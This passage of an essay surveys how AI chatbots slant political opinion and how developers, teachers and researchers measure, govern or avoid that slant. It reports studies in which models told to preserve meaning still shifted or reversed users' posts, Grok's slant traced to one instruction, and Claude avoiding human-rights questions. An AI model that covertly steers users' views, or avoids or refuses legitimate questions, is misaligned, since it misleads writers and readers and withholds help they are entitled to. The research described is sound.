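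*Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports that two Claude models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. It also reports that Anthropic's training encourages Claude to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A test that compares these two camps of American politics can show that one gets worse help, but it can't reveal an assumption that both share, such as that economic growth is good. It may also miss a third position, like that of the council members who want $13.50.

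The scores also depend on which model grades the replies. In a check on 250 prompts, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared its usual grader, a Claude model, with OpenAI's GPT-5. Their grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Suppose the restaurant owner gets a persuasive letter and the organiser gets a polite paragraph about how complex wages are. Whether that pair is even-handed depends on whether a polite non-answer counts as help. This question is close to the dispute over whether silence is neutral.

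The two companies' tests can therefore give opposite results for the same chatbot. A chatbot that wrote equally fiery speeches for each side would do well on Anthropic's comparison of paired replies, but OpenAI's grader might mark down both speeches as inflammatory. Neither company claims to have found the right measure. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports Anthropic's acknowledgment that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", and OpenAI treats political bias as an open research problem, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

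A third approach lets users set the standard for neutrality. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors asked people how they perceived chatbots' answers. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave answers that seemed more neutral and that more users trusted. This approach takes the decision away from the company, but it makes neutrality depend on who is asked. An answer that seems balanced to Americans might seem heavily slanted to Swedes, and a fair account of the evidence can seem slanted to people who have the facts wrong.

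A defender of the structural claim will say that all three standards confirm it, because somebody had to choose each of them. Engineers can reply that the measurements are still useful. If union organisers and restaurant owners read a hundred pairs of letters and agree that the help was equally good, then the slant between them is gone by a standard both accept. They may not care that the standard is itself a value. This reply works where rival camps can agree on a test, and on those questions removing net direction is a realistic goal. It doesn't show that the companies have achieved that goal. OpenAI reported a 30% reduction, the developers ran these tests themselves, and Particle.news reports that researchers want independent replication.

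### Letting models change only the form

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell proposed a way to leave less room for a model's values in *To protect science, we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (2023). They were worried about scientists who treat chatbots as sources of knowledge, because language models can produce plausible but false statements. They proposed that the user supply material she already trusts and ask the model only to change its form, such as by turning her notes into a paragraph or rewriting a technical abstract in plain language. "Zero-shot" means the model does this without first seeing examples of the task.

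The proposal brings a chatbot closer to the kind of tool Pitt had in mind, since the user provides the content. She can also compare the result with her notes. If the paragraph contains a number that her notes don't, she knows the chatbot added it.

But this check was designed to catch factual errors, and text can be slanted without containing any. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, imagine somebody who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for adapting lessons to students. An "improve" button turns this into an appeal to "embrace the potential of AI". The new version adds no checkable falsehood, but it endorses the technology much more warmly. The team, which includes Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, found that models shifted the opinions in people's posts even when told to preserve the meaning.

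A supporter of the proposal can answer that the writer is free to reject the change. She can see within seconds that "might be" has become "embrace" in a two-line post. But she would have to read a 40-page report to know what a 100-word summary of it had left out, and then she'd hardly need the summary. The safeguard is therefore weakest where a model saves the most work. It also doesn't help people who use chatbots to learn, because a student who asks for an explanation of inflation has no trusted text to supply.

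### Keeping AI out of some conversations

Abstainers can fully accept the structural claim and stop using AI. Their position doesn't require a neutral model or an agreed test of bias, and some of their arguments would apply even if both existed.

Joseph Weizenbaum made such an argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. He concluded that people shouldn't give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them, particularly tasks that call for wisdom or for respect and understanding between people. He would have objected even to a perfectly balanced computer judge, because it would still replace a person with a machine. His argument therefore covers rather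 few of the uses in dispute here. It applies much more to a condolence letter or a court's judgement than to a summary of a planning document.

In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), Olivia Guest and colleagues argue that universities have a duty to resist the AI industry's marketing and to protect critical thinking and academic freedom, and that rejecting AI in teaching and research should be a legitimate position. They compare AI products with tobacco and combustion engines, which societies also adopted before thinking hard about the harm. They also object that software companies add chatbots to programs that universities already use, so staff and students never get to decide whether to adopt them. A better model could answer some of these objections, but it would not give staff and students that choice.

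In March 2026, members of the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), a professional association of American writing teachers, affirmed that students and teachers in writing classes have a right to refuse generative AI, and even to refuse to open an account with it. CCCC's *2026 Resolutions* (2026) bases this right partly on academic freedom and partly on concern about homogenisation, the narrowing of differences between people's texts. It describes technologies as "never ideologically, culturally, or politically neutral", so these teachers reject AI on grounds much like those of the structural claim.

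The resolution also describes how the right would apply in a classroom. Teachers should never put a student's work into an AI system without consent, and they should disclose their own use of AI in grading and course design. Students who refuse should ideally have other assignments that don't cut them off from class discussion. The resolution has no legal force, and the association lost its charter four months later. Its parent body, the National Council of Teachers of English, cited finances, falling participation and governance problems (NCTE, 2026).

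Some people who use AI support a right to refuse it. In *The Right to Resist*, Furze (2025) defends colleagues who want no part in AI, although he teaches people how to use it. He doesn't accept that its arrival in schools and universities is inevitable.

AI in Society's blog post *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* (2026) argues that "right" is the wrong word for refusing AI. Teachers already decide which tools suit their courses, and mathematics departments worked out what to do about calculators without claiming a right to refuse them. If AI harms students' writing, teachers should keep it out for that reason, and they should have to show evidence of the harm. The post also questions whether anyone is being forced to use AI. In a 2025 survey by the American Association of University Professors, 15% of faculty reported that their institution mandated its use.

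The same survey supports the teachers more than the post suggests. It found that 81% of faculty have to use course software with built-in AI features. A teacher who has to use such software can decline to assign chatbot essays, but she may not be able to tell whether it has summarised a student's message before she reads it. She can refuse the feature only if the institution or the vendor provides a way to turn it off.

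LinkedIn removed one such feature for all its users. For more than two years it had offered to "enhance" members' posts with a language model. On 30 July 2026 it announced that a proofreader would replace the tool (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The company's product chief promised that the new feature "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice", according to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*.

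The change shows that a platform can narrow what AI does to people's writing without banning it. It is weaker evidence that platforms will do so to prevent slant. LinkedIn's stated concern was "slop" (low-quality or inauthentic posts), and it gave up little by dropping the tool. According to Entrepreneur, its then chief executive had already admitted in an interview that the tool was less popular than he had expected, because members feared that sounding like AI would hurt their reputations. Members can still paste in text from any chatbot.

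Even proofreading software relies on a judgment about what counts as a mistake. If a builder writes "me and my crew done the whole roof in a day" in a post, software that corrects the grammar makes him sound like somebody else. The writing teachers' association objected to that kind of correction in a 1974 resolution on students' right to their own language. Still, software that only changes "done" to "did" has far fewer opportunities to shift an opinion than software that rewrites the post, and its changes are easier to see.

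### What abstainers still read

People who never use a chatbot still read what others produce with one. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* that Pew Research Center researchers found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026, compared with about 2% five years earlier. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the share was more than a third. On LinkedIn, the detection company Pangram classified over 40% of long posts as entirely AI-generated.

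These figures are approximate, because detection software makes mistakes. ChatGPT didn't exist in the summer of 2021, so some of the 2% from that time may be false alarms. But Pangram's figure counts only posts that AI wrote completely, not those that people wrote and then had a chatbot polish. The polished posts matter at least as much to the question of slant, because readers take them for the unaided views of someone they know.

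Refusing to use AI can therefore lower a person's exposure, but not to zero. Suppose a teacher reads 50 AI-written posts a week and also asks a chatbot 30 questions. If she gives up the chatbot, her encounters with AI text fall from 80 a week to 50. Her posts also no longer pass through a model, so her readers' exposure falls slightly too. In simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, opinion across a network shifted less when fewer members used AI to edit their posts.

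Platforms can reduce exposure to AI-generated text for people who can't easily avoid it themselves. LinkedIn reported that views of posts it classed as slop had fallen by 40% within a few weeks, and Substack, a newsletter platform, has begun to let readers scan posts for signs of AI. Both measures work best on obviously artificial text and would probably miss a carefully edited letter with a mild slant.

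### What takes AI's place

Critics of abstention also point out that something has to replace the chatbot, and that it will have values of its own. A student who doesn't ask a chatbot about the minimum wage may ask her father, or read a pamphlet from the restaurant association. *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* argues that if ideological assumptions are a reason to refuse AI in the classroom, they are also a reason to refuse plagiarism detectors, peer review platforms and email, which carry them too. The writing teachers' own history supports the critics' argument. Their association had to defend students' dialects in 1974 because human teachers were already pushing everyone towards one standard of English.

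A class that works without AI escapes the direct influence of AI systems on its work, even if other influences replace it. That is all abstainers need to show here, so this objection succeeds only against those who expect a classroom without AI to be free of values. Abstainers can add that the replacements differ from one another. Thirty students who ask thirty parents about the minimum wage will hear many different slants, whereas thirty who ask the same chatbot may hear much the same one.

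The replacement may also be worse. A student whose only other source is the restaurant association's pamphlet could well get a fairer account from a chatbot. Abstention also hurts some people more than others. A nurse who writes in her third language may need AI to write a letter the council will take seriously, and a rule against AI-edited letters would favor people who write easily without it. These problems are a reason to keep AI out of particular settings, such as a jury's deliberations or a first-year writing course, rather than ban it generally.

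Partial abstention also preserves a group of people with whom researchers can compare AI's users, whether or not the alternatives to AI are better. Suppose an AI tutor moves its pupils' opinions by four points over a year. If only half the classes in a city use the tutor, researchers can measure most of the shift by comparing them with the other half. If every class uses it, researchers can only compare this year's pupils with last year's, and they won't know whether the tutor or something else, such as an election, caused the change.

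The comparison is imperfect because influence spreads. If pupils without the tutor pick up one point from friends who have it, the difference between the groups will be three points instead of four, and researchers will underestimate the effect. A more serious problem is that people who refuse AI may already differ from those who use it. Teachers who reject the tutor might hold different political views and pass some of them on to their pupils. A school authority could avoid this by drawing lots to decide which classes get the tutor first, which would be easy if it already planned to introduce the tutor gradually.

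## The case for governing the influence

Even if nobody can build a chatbot without values, governing those values is justified only if people can change the size or direction of the chatbot's influence and the benefits of the change outweigh its drawbacks. The weather, for example, affects people's moods, but no agency regulates that influence because nobody can make it stronger or weaker.

### The argument from degrees

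Fisher and colleagues take the first premise from Raz's remark that neutrality comes in degrees. A city can't prevent every road death while people drive, but speed limits still save lives. Similarly, a chatbot that shifts letters to the council by two points on a 100-point scale distorts the debate less than one that shifts them by six, even if no chatbot can avoid shifting them entirely.

Governing can mean several things. In the minimum wage dispute, a developer can reduce a slant by retraining a model that keeps opening its summaries with job losses. The council can limit the influence by keeping AI summaries out of its official leaflet, and the company can disclose the instructions it gave the chatbot. If the union organiser thinks a summary is unfair, she can contest it, provided somebody has to answer her complaint, and the company can then correct it. Contesting and correcting don't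 require anyone to agree on a neutral point, because the organiser only has to show that something important is missing.

Reducing influence does require a way to measure it, and tests such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's can give conflicting results for the same chatbot. Dai and Xiao recommend keeping conflicting measures side by side and setting a tolerance for each, because every measure reflects some group's idea of fairness. They also warn that a model trained towards a single score tends to exploit that score's quirks. If the score rewarded equal word counts, for example, the model could pad the weaker case with filler.

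A developer who uses several measures of neutrality can reject any version of a chatbot that is worse than another on all of them. When one measure improves and another gets worse, somebody has to decide which matters more. The argument from degrees therefore shows that some chatbots are more neutral than others, but it doesn't rank every pair.

### The parallel with choice architecture

Economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) made a similar argument about employers and governments in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*. They observed that defaults, framing and starting points inevitably influence people's choices. An employer with a pension scheme must either enrol new staff unless they opt out or leave them out unless they opt in, and the choice affects how many of them save. Since some default is unavoidable, they argued, the employer should pick one that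 leaves people better off and let them opt out. In a shorter article that year, they called whether to be paternalistic the "less interesting question" and wanted to discuss how to choose among the options.

They later named the arrangement of options "choice architecture", and used "nudge" for a feature of it that steers people predictably without forbidding anything or changing their economic incentives much. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, "No website lacks a design". Likewise, a chatbot's answers always have a tone and present their points in some order.

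The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accepted part of this argument in a 2010 essay, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length. They agreed that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable, but held that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if people would have been influenced just as strongly without it. They thought a government that flashed the subliminal message "Brush your teeth!" during television programs might threaten liberty more than one that fined drivers for not wearing seat belts, because a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has at least made the decision herself.

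Chatbots can steer people in both ways. If a chatbot tells the restaurant owner that it won't write a letter against the wage increase, he can write one himself or try another product. If it writes him a weak letter, he may send it without realising that the organiser got a better one. By Hausman and Welch's reasoning, the weak letter is worse, even though the refusal helps him less.

Another critic, the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, argued that although a government has to set some default, it can decline to use that control to improve people's welfare. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, add that a neutral arrangement is sometimes possible. For example, a doctor could say that a drug halves the risk of a stroke, or that it lowers the risk from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. The second description gives the actual numbers, which removes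 much of the slant. They argue that where no neutral arrangement exists, the direction of a nudge still needs its own justification.

These criticisms apply to any company that argues, "Our model must have some values, so we may give it ours." Every summary has to open with something, for example, but a company that favors higher wages would still need a reason to open every summary with rising rents.

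But the critics' contrast between deliberate and accidental influence is harder to apply to a chatbot. The closest thing to a chatbot that nobody has deliberately shaped is a model that has completed only its first stage of training, before raters have scored any of its answers. It would be a poor assistant, its answers would still reflect the outlooks in its training text, and releasing it would also be a decision by the company.

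In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) explain why leaving an arrangement alone may be no more innocent than changing it. They adapt Thaler and Sunstein's example of Carolyn, who manages a school cafeteria and knows that students tend to take the food they notice first. She arranges the food to promote healthy eating, but loses her job after a customer objects to being manipulated. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to arrange the food in nearly the same order as she did. James, who has the same expertise as Carolyn, takes over, sees what the arrangement will do and leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has as much or as little reason to complain about James as about Carolyn, because both could predict the effects of every option.

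Ivanković and Moles contrast these two with Naïve Bill, who knows the effect of only one arrangement and tries it on his customers. The customer may fairly complain about Bill, because he could have avoided steering anybody. They don't discuss chatbots, but a company that has tested its model on thousands of matched requests resembles Carolyn more than Bill. If the company finds that the model's drafts lean by six points, releasing the model unchanged is as much a choice as correcting it.

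Some critics of nudging would avoid the problem by arranging the options at random. Ivanković and Moles reply that nobody knows what a randomised park or a randomised diagnosis would look like, and that a random cafeteria layout might give the best spot to iron-enriched food that harms people with a rare disease. If the manager rules out harmful layouts, she is again choosing how to arrange the food. Developers have more scope for randomising than doctors do. A chatbot could randomly choose which camp's arguments come first, and over thousands of readers neither camp would gain from the order. If it also chose facts at random, some residents would learn nothing about the wage increase except the restaurant association's survey.

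The argument from reliable prediction supports governing an AI system's influence, but not steering it in any particular direction. Ivanković and Moles call their version neutral about the direction. A company that accepts the argument still has to decide what the chatbot should tell someone who asks about the wage.

### One question, four kinds of answer

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating political neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the systems in use. Each has a short formula in which M is the model, x is the user's request, and M(x) is the answer. Suppose a resident asks, "Should the council raise the minimum wage to $15?"

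The chatbot could refuse by saying, "I don't answer questions about how the council should vote." This is written M(x) = ∅, meaning an answer with no content. The resident knows that the chatbot has refused, but she has learned nothing. Refusal can also withhold information people need, such as what legal rights a minority has. If a chatbot refuses the organiser's requests but not the restaurant owner's, the pattern is biased even though no single refusal contains an opinion.

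An AI system asked whether to raise the minimum wage could avoid the question by replying, "The minimum wage is the lowest hourly pay that the law allows." A reply M(x) to a question x counts as avoidance if dist(M(x), {y\*}) > k, where y\* is the direct answer, dist is the distance in meaning between two texts, and k is the threshold for avoidance. A reply that meets this condition can still be slanted. "Rents have risen 20% since the last increase" also avoids a yes or no, but it helps supporters of a raise.

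In the third technique, reasonable pluralism, the chatbot presents every reasonable view: "Supporters say that workers can't afford their rents. Opponents expect employers to cut jobs and hours. Some council members would settle for $13.50." The formula is M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ}, where m is the number of reasonable views. In this answer m is three, but a resident who thinks there should be no minimum wage would say it is at least four.

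Finally, the chatbot could take a side and label it, which Fisher and colleagues call output transparency. It might answer, "Yes, because the average affected worker would gain $3,000 a year. This answer gives more weight to total earnings than to the people who would lose their jobs." The formula is M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)}, where yᵢ is an answer with bias i and b(i) describes that bias. The description helps only if it is accurate. Fisher and colleagues warn that a model asked to examine its own bias may amplify it, and they knew of no separate tool built to detect political bias.

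### Whole systems and the whole market

At the level of the system, uniform neutrality means giving everybody much the same answer. In the formula M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), K and L are two sets of background information, such as the user's location. The resident should get the same explanation of the wage increase whether she lives in a rich district or a poor one. K and L can also describe the topic, so a chatbot should express similar sentiments about Trump and Obama when asked how it feels about them. But Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that individual answers can remain biased. For example, a chatbot would meet this standard if it told every resident to oppose the increase.

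Reflective neutrality is nearly the opposite. The developer gives every user Uⱼ with bias j a model Mⱼ with the same bias, so the organiser hears the union's case and the restaurant owner hears the association's. Fisher and colleagues take the name from therapists who repeat a patient's thoughts to stay neutral, though therapists don't usually add new arguments for those thoughts, as a model can. The developer no longer pushes everyone in one direction, but the result is hard to distinguish from sycophancy, which most engineers regard as a fault.

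With system transparency, the developer publishes a description of the system's bias, B(i), alongside the system, Mᵢ. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" modelled on food labels. It might show separately a model's leanings on economic questions, social questions and trust in the establishment, as well as who rated its answers during training. Different countries and languages would need different labels, because the same model may lean differently in each.

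Fisher and colleagues hope that, across the whole market, many differently biased systems will balance one another. Their condition, Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k, requires the variance of n systems' answers (the average squared distance from their mean) to exceed a chosen threshold k. Suppose five chatbots stand at 30, 45, 50, 55 and 70 on the wage question. Their variance is 170. Five others at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 have a variance of 200, so they count as more diverse although all of them favor the increase. The formula also ignores how many people use each system, so a market with one dominant system and four tiny rivals could meet the condition.

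Fisher and colleagues rate the eight techniques on whether they give users helpful information, avoid harm, are easy to interpret, treat all viewpoints impartially, and let users control what they see.

| Technique | Helpful | Safe | Clear | Fair | User control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
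| Output transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform neutrality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reflective neutrality | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| System transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diversity | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No technique has all five qualities, and every technique is either safe or under the user's control, never both. Developers who want both would have to combine techniques, for example by refusing dangerous requests and giving several views on ordinary political ones. The ratings are Fisher and colleagues' judgements, not measurements, and some are debatable. The team rates refusal as fair, for example, but argues elsewhere in the paper that taking no position favors the stronger side.

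### Testing the techniques on real models

Fisher and colleagues also tested which of the four answer-level techniques existing models used. They first drew up a decision tree to choose the right technique for each request. The wage question asks for an opinion, doesn't force a viewpoint and has a few commonly debated positions, so the tree leads to reasonable pluralism. "Respond as a U.S. Republican" forces a viewpoint and leads to output transparency. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for a balanced overview, so the model should avoid it or give partial information. The model doesn't need to balance its answer to "Should we have slavery?"

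The questions covered 150 contested political topics, 44 practical matters of voting, 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 30 harmful requests and 17 conspiracy theories. The reported results are mainly for four models from 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

GPT-4o came closest to the team's expectations. It gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of the contested topics and refused all the harmful requests. R1 took a side without saying so on 20.8% of the contested topics, and Llama on 8.1%. Claude was the most cautious. It gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of the human rights questions and avoided another 16.7%, although the team had expected a direct answer to all of them.

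GPT-4o also sorted the answers into categories, which may have favored its own answers. When two people checked a sample of 15 answers from each set of questions, the agreement rate was 75%. With labels that rough, small gaps between models mean little, though the gap between GPT-4o and R1 is probably too large to come from labelling errors.

More importantly, the test recorded the form of an answer, not its fairness. An answer that gives the union's best argument and the restaurant association's worst would still count as pluralist. GPT-4o's score therefore shows only that developers can get a model to present several views almost every time. Researchers would need a test such as Anthropic's comparison of paired requests to find out whether the model presents those views equally well, and an experiment to find out whether readers are less swayed.

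### Inevitability as an excuse

A company accused of slant may answer that every chatbot has values. Critics of the structural claim worry that companies will often give this answer, which is true but can distract from the company's own choices.

Suppose a company tests two versions of its writing assistant. One shifts letters by six points and the other by two, and the company releases the first because users enjoy it more. At most two of the six points were unavoidable, so the company chose the other four. It may have had good reasons, perhaps because the second version wrote badly, but it should have to give them and can't just claim that the whole shift was inevitable.

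Ivanković and Moles hold that Carolyn can't be at fault for picking some arrangement of the food, because she had to pick one, but that she must answer for the arrangement she picked. They also give little weight to the defence that she never intended the harm, citing experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people often treated a harm that someone merely foresaw as intended. A company that knows about a six-point lean can't clear itself by saying truthfully that it has no political aims.

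This reasoning depends on what a company can predict, which creates a loophole. A company that never tests its chatbot can say it didn't know about the chatbot's lean. Accountability therefore requires a duty to look for effects as well as to answer for known ones. Looking for effects seems a reasonable duty for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but less so for a student who releases a small model for free.

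### Power for those who govern

Whoever corrects a chatbot's slant also decides which way to move it. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes a similar worry about governments. Critics say nudges are less conspicuous than taxes or bans, so citizens find them harder to control, and a government that nudges widely gains unchecked power over people. A government that could adjust chatbots' answers on taxation would have this kind of power.

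Fisher and colleagues see the danger even in their mild proposal for a label. A ruling party could require every label to state how strongly a model supports the current leader, which would give companies a reason to raise the score. Fisher and colleagues suggest that independent civil society groups could draw up the labels instead, but these groups have little money and usually rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

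How much power regulation gives officials over what citizens read depends on the measure. An official who can make a company publish its system prompt has much less than one who can rewrite it, and a body that answers users' complaints one at a time has less than a ministry that approves models before release. This is a reason to prefer disclosure and complaints where they work, and to demand more evidence before anyone prescribes what a chatbot should say. Leaving everything to the companies would leave the power with them, since they already write the chatbots' instructions.

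Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a government should use only nudges it would be able and willing to defend in public. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff point out that this rule never requires the government to actually defend them. They describe proposals for an official register of nudges and an ombudsman to handle complaints. A similar register for chatbots could list companies' standing instructions on contested subjects. Residents could then look up whether a company had instructed their chatbot to recommend compromise.

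Ivanković and Moles also distinguish between telling people that a kind of nudge exists and telling them about each particular one. The notice "This assistant may be biased" does only the first. Software that highlights a sentence it has just made more enthusiastic does the second, which gives the writer a better chance to change it back. Neither kind of notice helps a writer who stops reading it. Ivanković and Moles imagine a student who studies the cafeteria's warning posters for several days, then stops noticing them when he gets busy with exams.

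### False balance

Requiring a chatbot to present both sides can mislead readers when one side has much better evidence. If 95 of 100 specialists agree on something and the chatbot gives each view one paragraph, a reader may think the specialists are evenly divided. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". They also note that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so a chatbot might have to include worse information to look neutral.

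Their decision tree partly deals with this problem by reserving pluralism for matters that people actually debate. But somebody has to decide which matters those are, and Fisher and colleagues concede that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" doesn't fit neatly into their tree. Claude's answers on human rights show how the problem can arise by accident. A model that has learned to offer several perspectives may do so even when a user asks about a right that nearly every government has formally endorsed.

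A better rule would separate the question of what will happen from whether it is worth it. A chatbot should report the economists' estimate of job losses with more confidence than the restaurant association's survey, but it can set out several answers to whether the gain in pay justifies those losses. This reduces false balance, though the chatbot still has to judge whose estimates to trust.

### Evidence that would defeat the case

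The second premise of the argument, that governing is worthwhile, depends on empirical facts. Reducing a chatbot's slant protects people's opinions only if they would otherwise adopt some of it. No experiment can show that people adopt none of it, but large ones could show that they adopt too little to matter, even when millions of people are pushed the same way. Rules meant to protect those opinions would then be pointless, but there would still be some reason to govern writing tools, because slanted letters could mislead the council about what residents think.

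Governing the influence might also not be enough. Suppose a model moves people's opinions by six points, and still moves them by 5.5 after developers have retrained it, added warnings and offered competing systems. The law could then make companies answer for the influence but could do little to reduce it, and the case for keeping AI out of juries and classrooms would be much stronger. There are some grounds for concern. In experiments that Fisher and colleagues cite, biased models swayed the political decisions even of people who knew about the bias.

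A measure can also do more harm than the slant it removes. If a chatbot leans by two points and the company responds by blocking every question about the wage, low-paid residents lose an explanation that may have been useful despite its lean. If developers could instead remove the net slant with few drawbacks, to the satisfaction of both the union and the restaurant association, governance would involve little more than checking that the slant had not returned.

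## Does the slant survive attempts to remove it?

Tsirtsis and colleagues told nine language models to leave people's opinions alone, an obvious way to remove a chatbot's slant, but all nine still shifted what people had written.

### Editing without changing the meaning

The team used human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and the minimum wage. The models turned one-sentence arguments into social media posts and improved existing Twitter posts. In the system prompt, the team instructed them to keep "the user's voice and meaning". Eight of the models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

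To measure shifts in opinion, the researchers scored each text using embedding models, which convert a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the lists of texts known to be in favor and, separately, those of texts known to be against. A new text scores near 1 if its list resembles the supporters' average and near 0 if it resembles the opponents'. Five embedding models scored every text, and the more accurate models had more weight in the final score. Together they identified the correct side for 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments.

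The bias is the edited text's score minus the original's. One person wrote sarcastically that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made them ugly, and added the hashtag #feminist. The post scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, replaced it with a proud statement that speaking up for equality makes the writer "unapologetically beautiful", which scored 0.965, a bias of 0.261. The writer is a feminist in both versions and might well accept the edit, but would seem enthusiastic to readers instead of fed up.

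Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, shifted opinion significantly on all six topics in the Twitter set. It moved posts towards feminism, abortion rights, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and away from atheism. The other models behaved similarly, apart from a few combinations of model and topic with no clear shift.

A model that favors both Clinton and Trump isn't simply partisan. Part of the slant is probably a tendency to make a post warmer towards whatever it is about. That could also explain the exception for atheism, because some of the posts supporting atheism mocked religion, and making a joke about the crucifixion warmer makes it sound religious. But warmth can't explain the results on the death penalty. Between 11% and 23% of arguments for it, depending on the model, became arguments against it, while at most about 2% of arguments against it became arguments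 for it.

The researchers left such reversals out of their main bias figures because they assumed few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that scored as supporting it, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so with 19%. The scoring was right only 82% of the time on feminism, so some of these reversals are probably scoring errors, but both models were scored the same way. Since the slant varies threefold between models, it isn't a fixed consequence of having software edit a post. But the newer model, Luna, still had a slant on the minimum wage, where it reversed 8% of the arguments against and only 1% of those in favor.

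The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion by having it complete a sentence that began "I believe that". The models' opinions predicted the bias in their editing only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, which means they account for about 17% of the variation in bias. Their stated opinions favored atheism, for example, but their edits slanted posts against it. A company that tests its chatbot only by asking for its opinions could therefore approve one that slants users' writing, and training the chatbot to state balanced opinions might not change how it edits.

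When the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt telling Gemma that it supported conservative views, its edits became less biased in favor of abortion rights, and stronger wording reversed the bias. Some wording in between would presumably remove the bias on abortion, but the same sentence also affects edits on other topics. Without it, Gemma shifted posts towards both Clinton and Trump. A conservative prompt reduced the shift towards Clinton but increased the one towards Trump, so making the wording stronger or weaker can't remove both.

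This experiment may overstate how hard the slant is to remove. Some requests were to make a post "more engaging", which conflicts with keeping its meaning, and most of the nine models are small.

### One sentence in Grok's instructions

X, formerly Twitter, has an "Explain this post" button that asks Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested it with 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. They sent each post to Grok five times, using the instructions X had published, and Grok answered with three one-sentence claims each time. GPT-5.4 sorted the resulting 1,170 claims into pro-choice, neutral and pro-life.

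When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When it was pro-life, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points.

X's instructions included four guidelines for a good explanation, which the team removed one at a time. One called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects.) Adding this guideline to the other three widened the gap by 20 points. Without it, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant.

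Some bias may have remained. Subtracting 20 from 24 leaves a gap of about four points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of 78 posts with such a wide interval. The posts were also ten years old and all about one subject.

Engineers can cite this audit as a case where a slant had an identifiable cause that a company could delete in a minute. Defenders of the structural claim can reply that the guideline looks harmless, since it also tells Grok to "remain objective", and that the other guidelines changed the answers too. The one asking for directly relevant context increased the number of neutral claims, and the one asking for scientific evidence reduced it. X can delete any of these guidelines, but if it wants explanations, something has to determine what a good one contains.

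The audit also helps explain why telling the editing models to preserve meaning didn't work. Grok's slant came mostly from an instruction, so removing the instruction removed most of the slant. The editing models had no such instruction, so their slant probably came from training, and asking them to preserve meaning didn't undo that training.

### What writers let through

People usually read a model's draft before sending it. Röttger and colleagues tested whether this protects the writer's opinion. In the summer of 2025, they asked 1,501 British adults about three political propositions each, drawn from 100 balanced between left and right. The writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons in bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph, and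 the writers edited it until it reflected their opinions.

Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually by a few words. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to the one they had already written. In just over half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions without knowing that AI was involved, and AI help changed the average rating on every dimension. On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI-assisted text 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and its writers 9.6 points more optimistic, 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The writers also seemed less angry, richer, better educated and more likely to be native English speakers.

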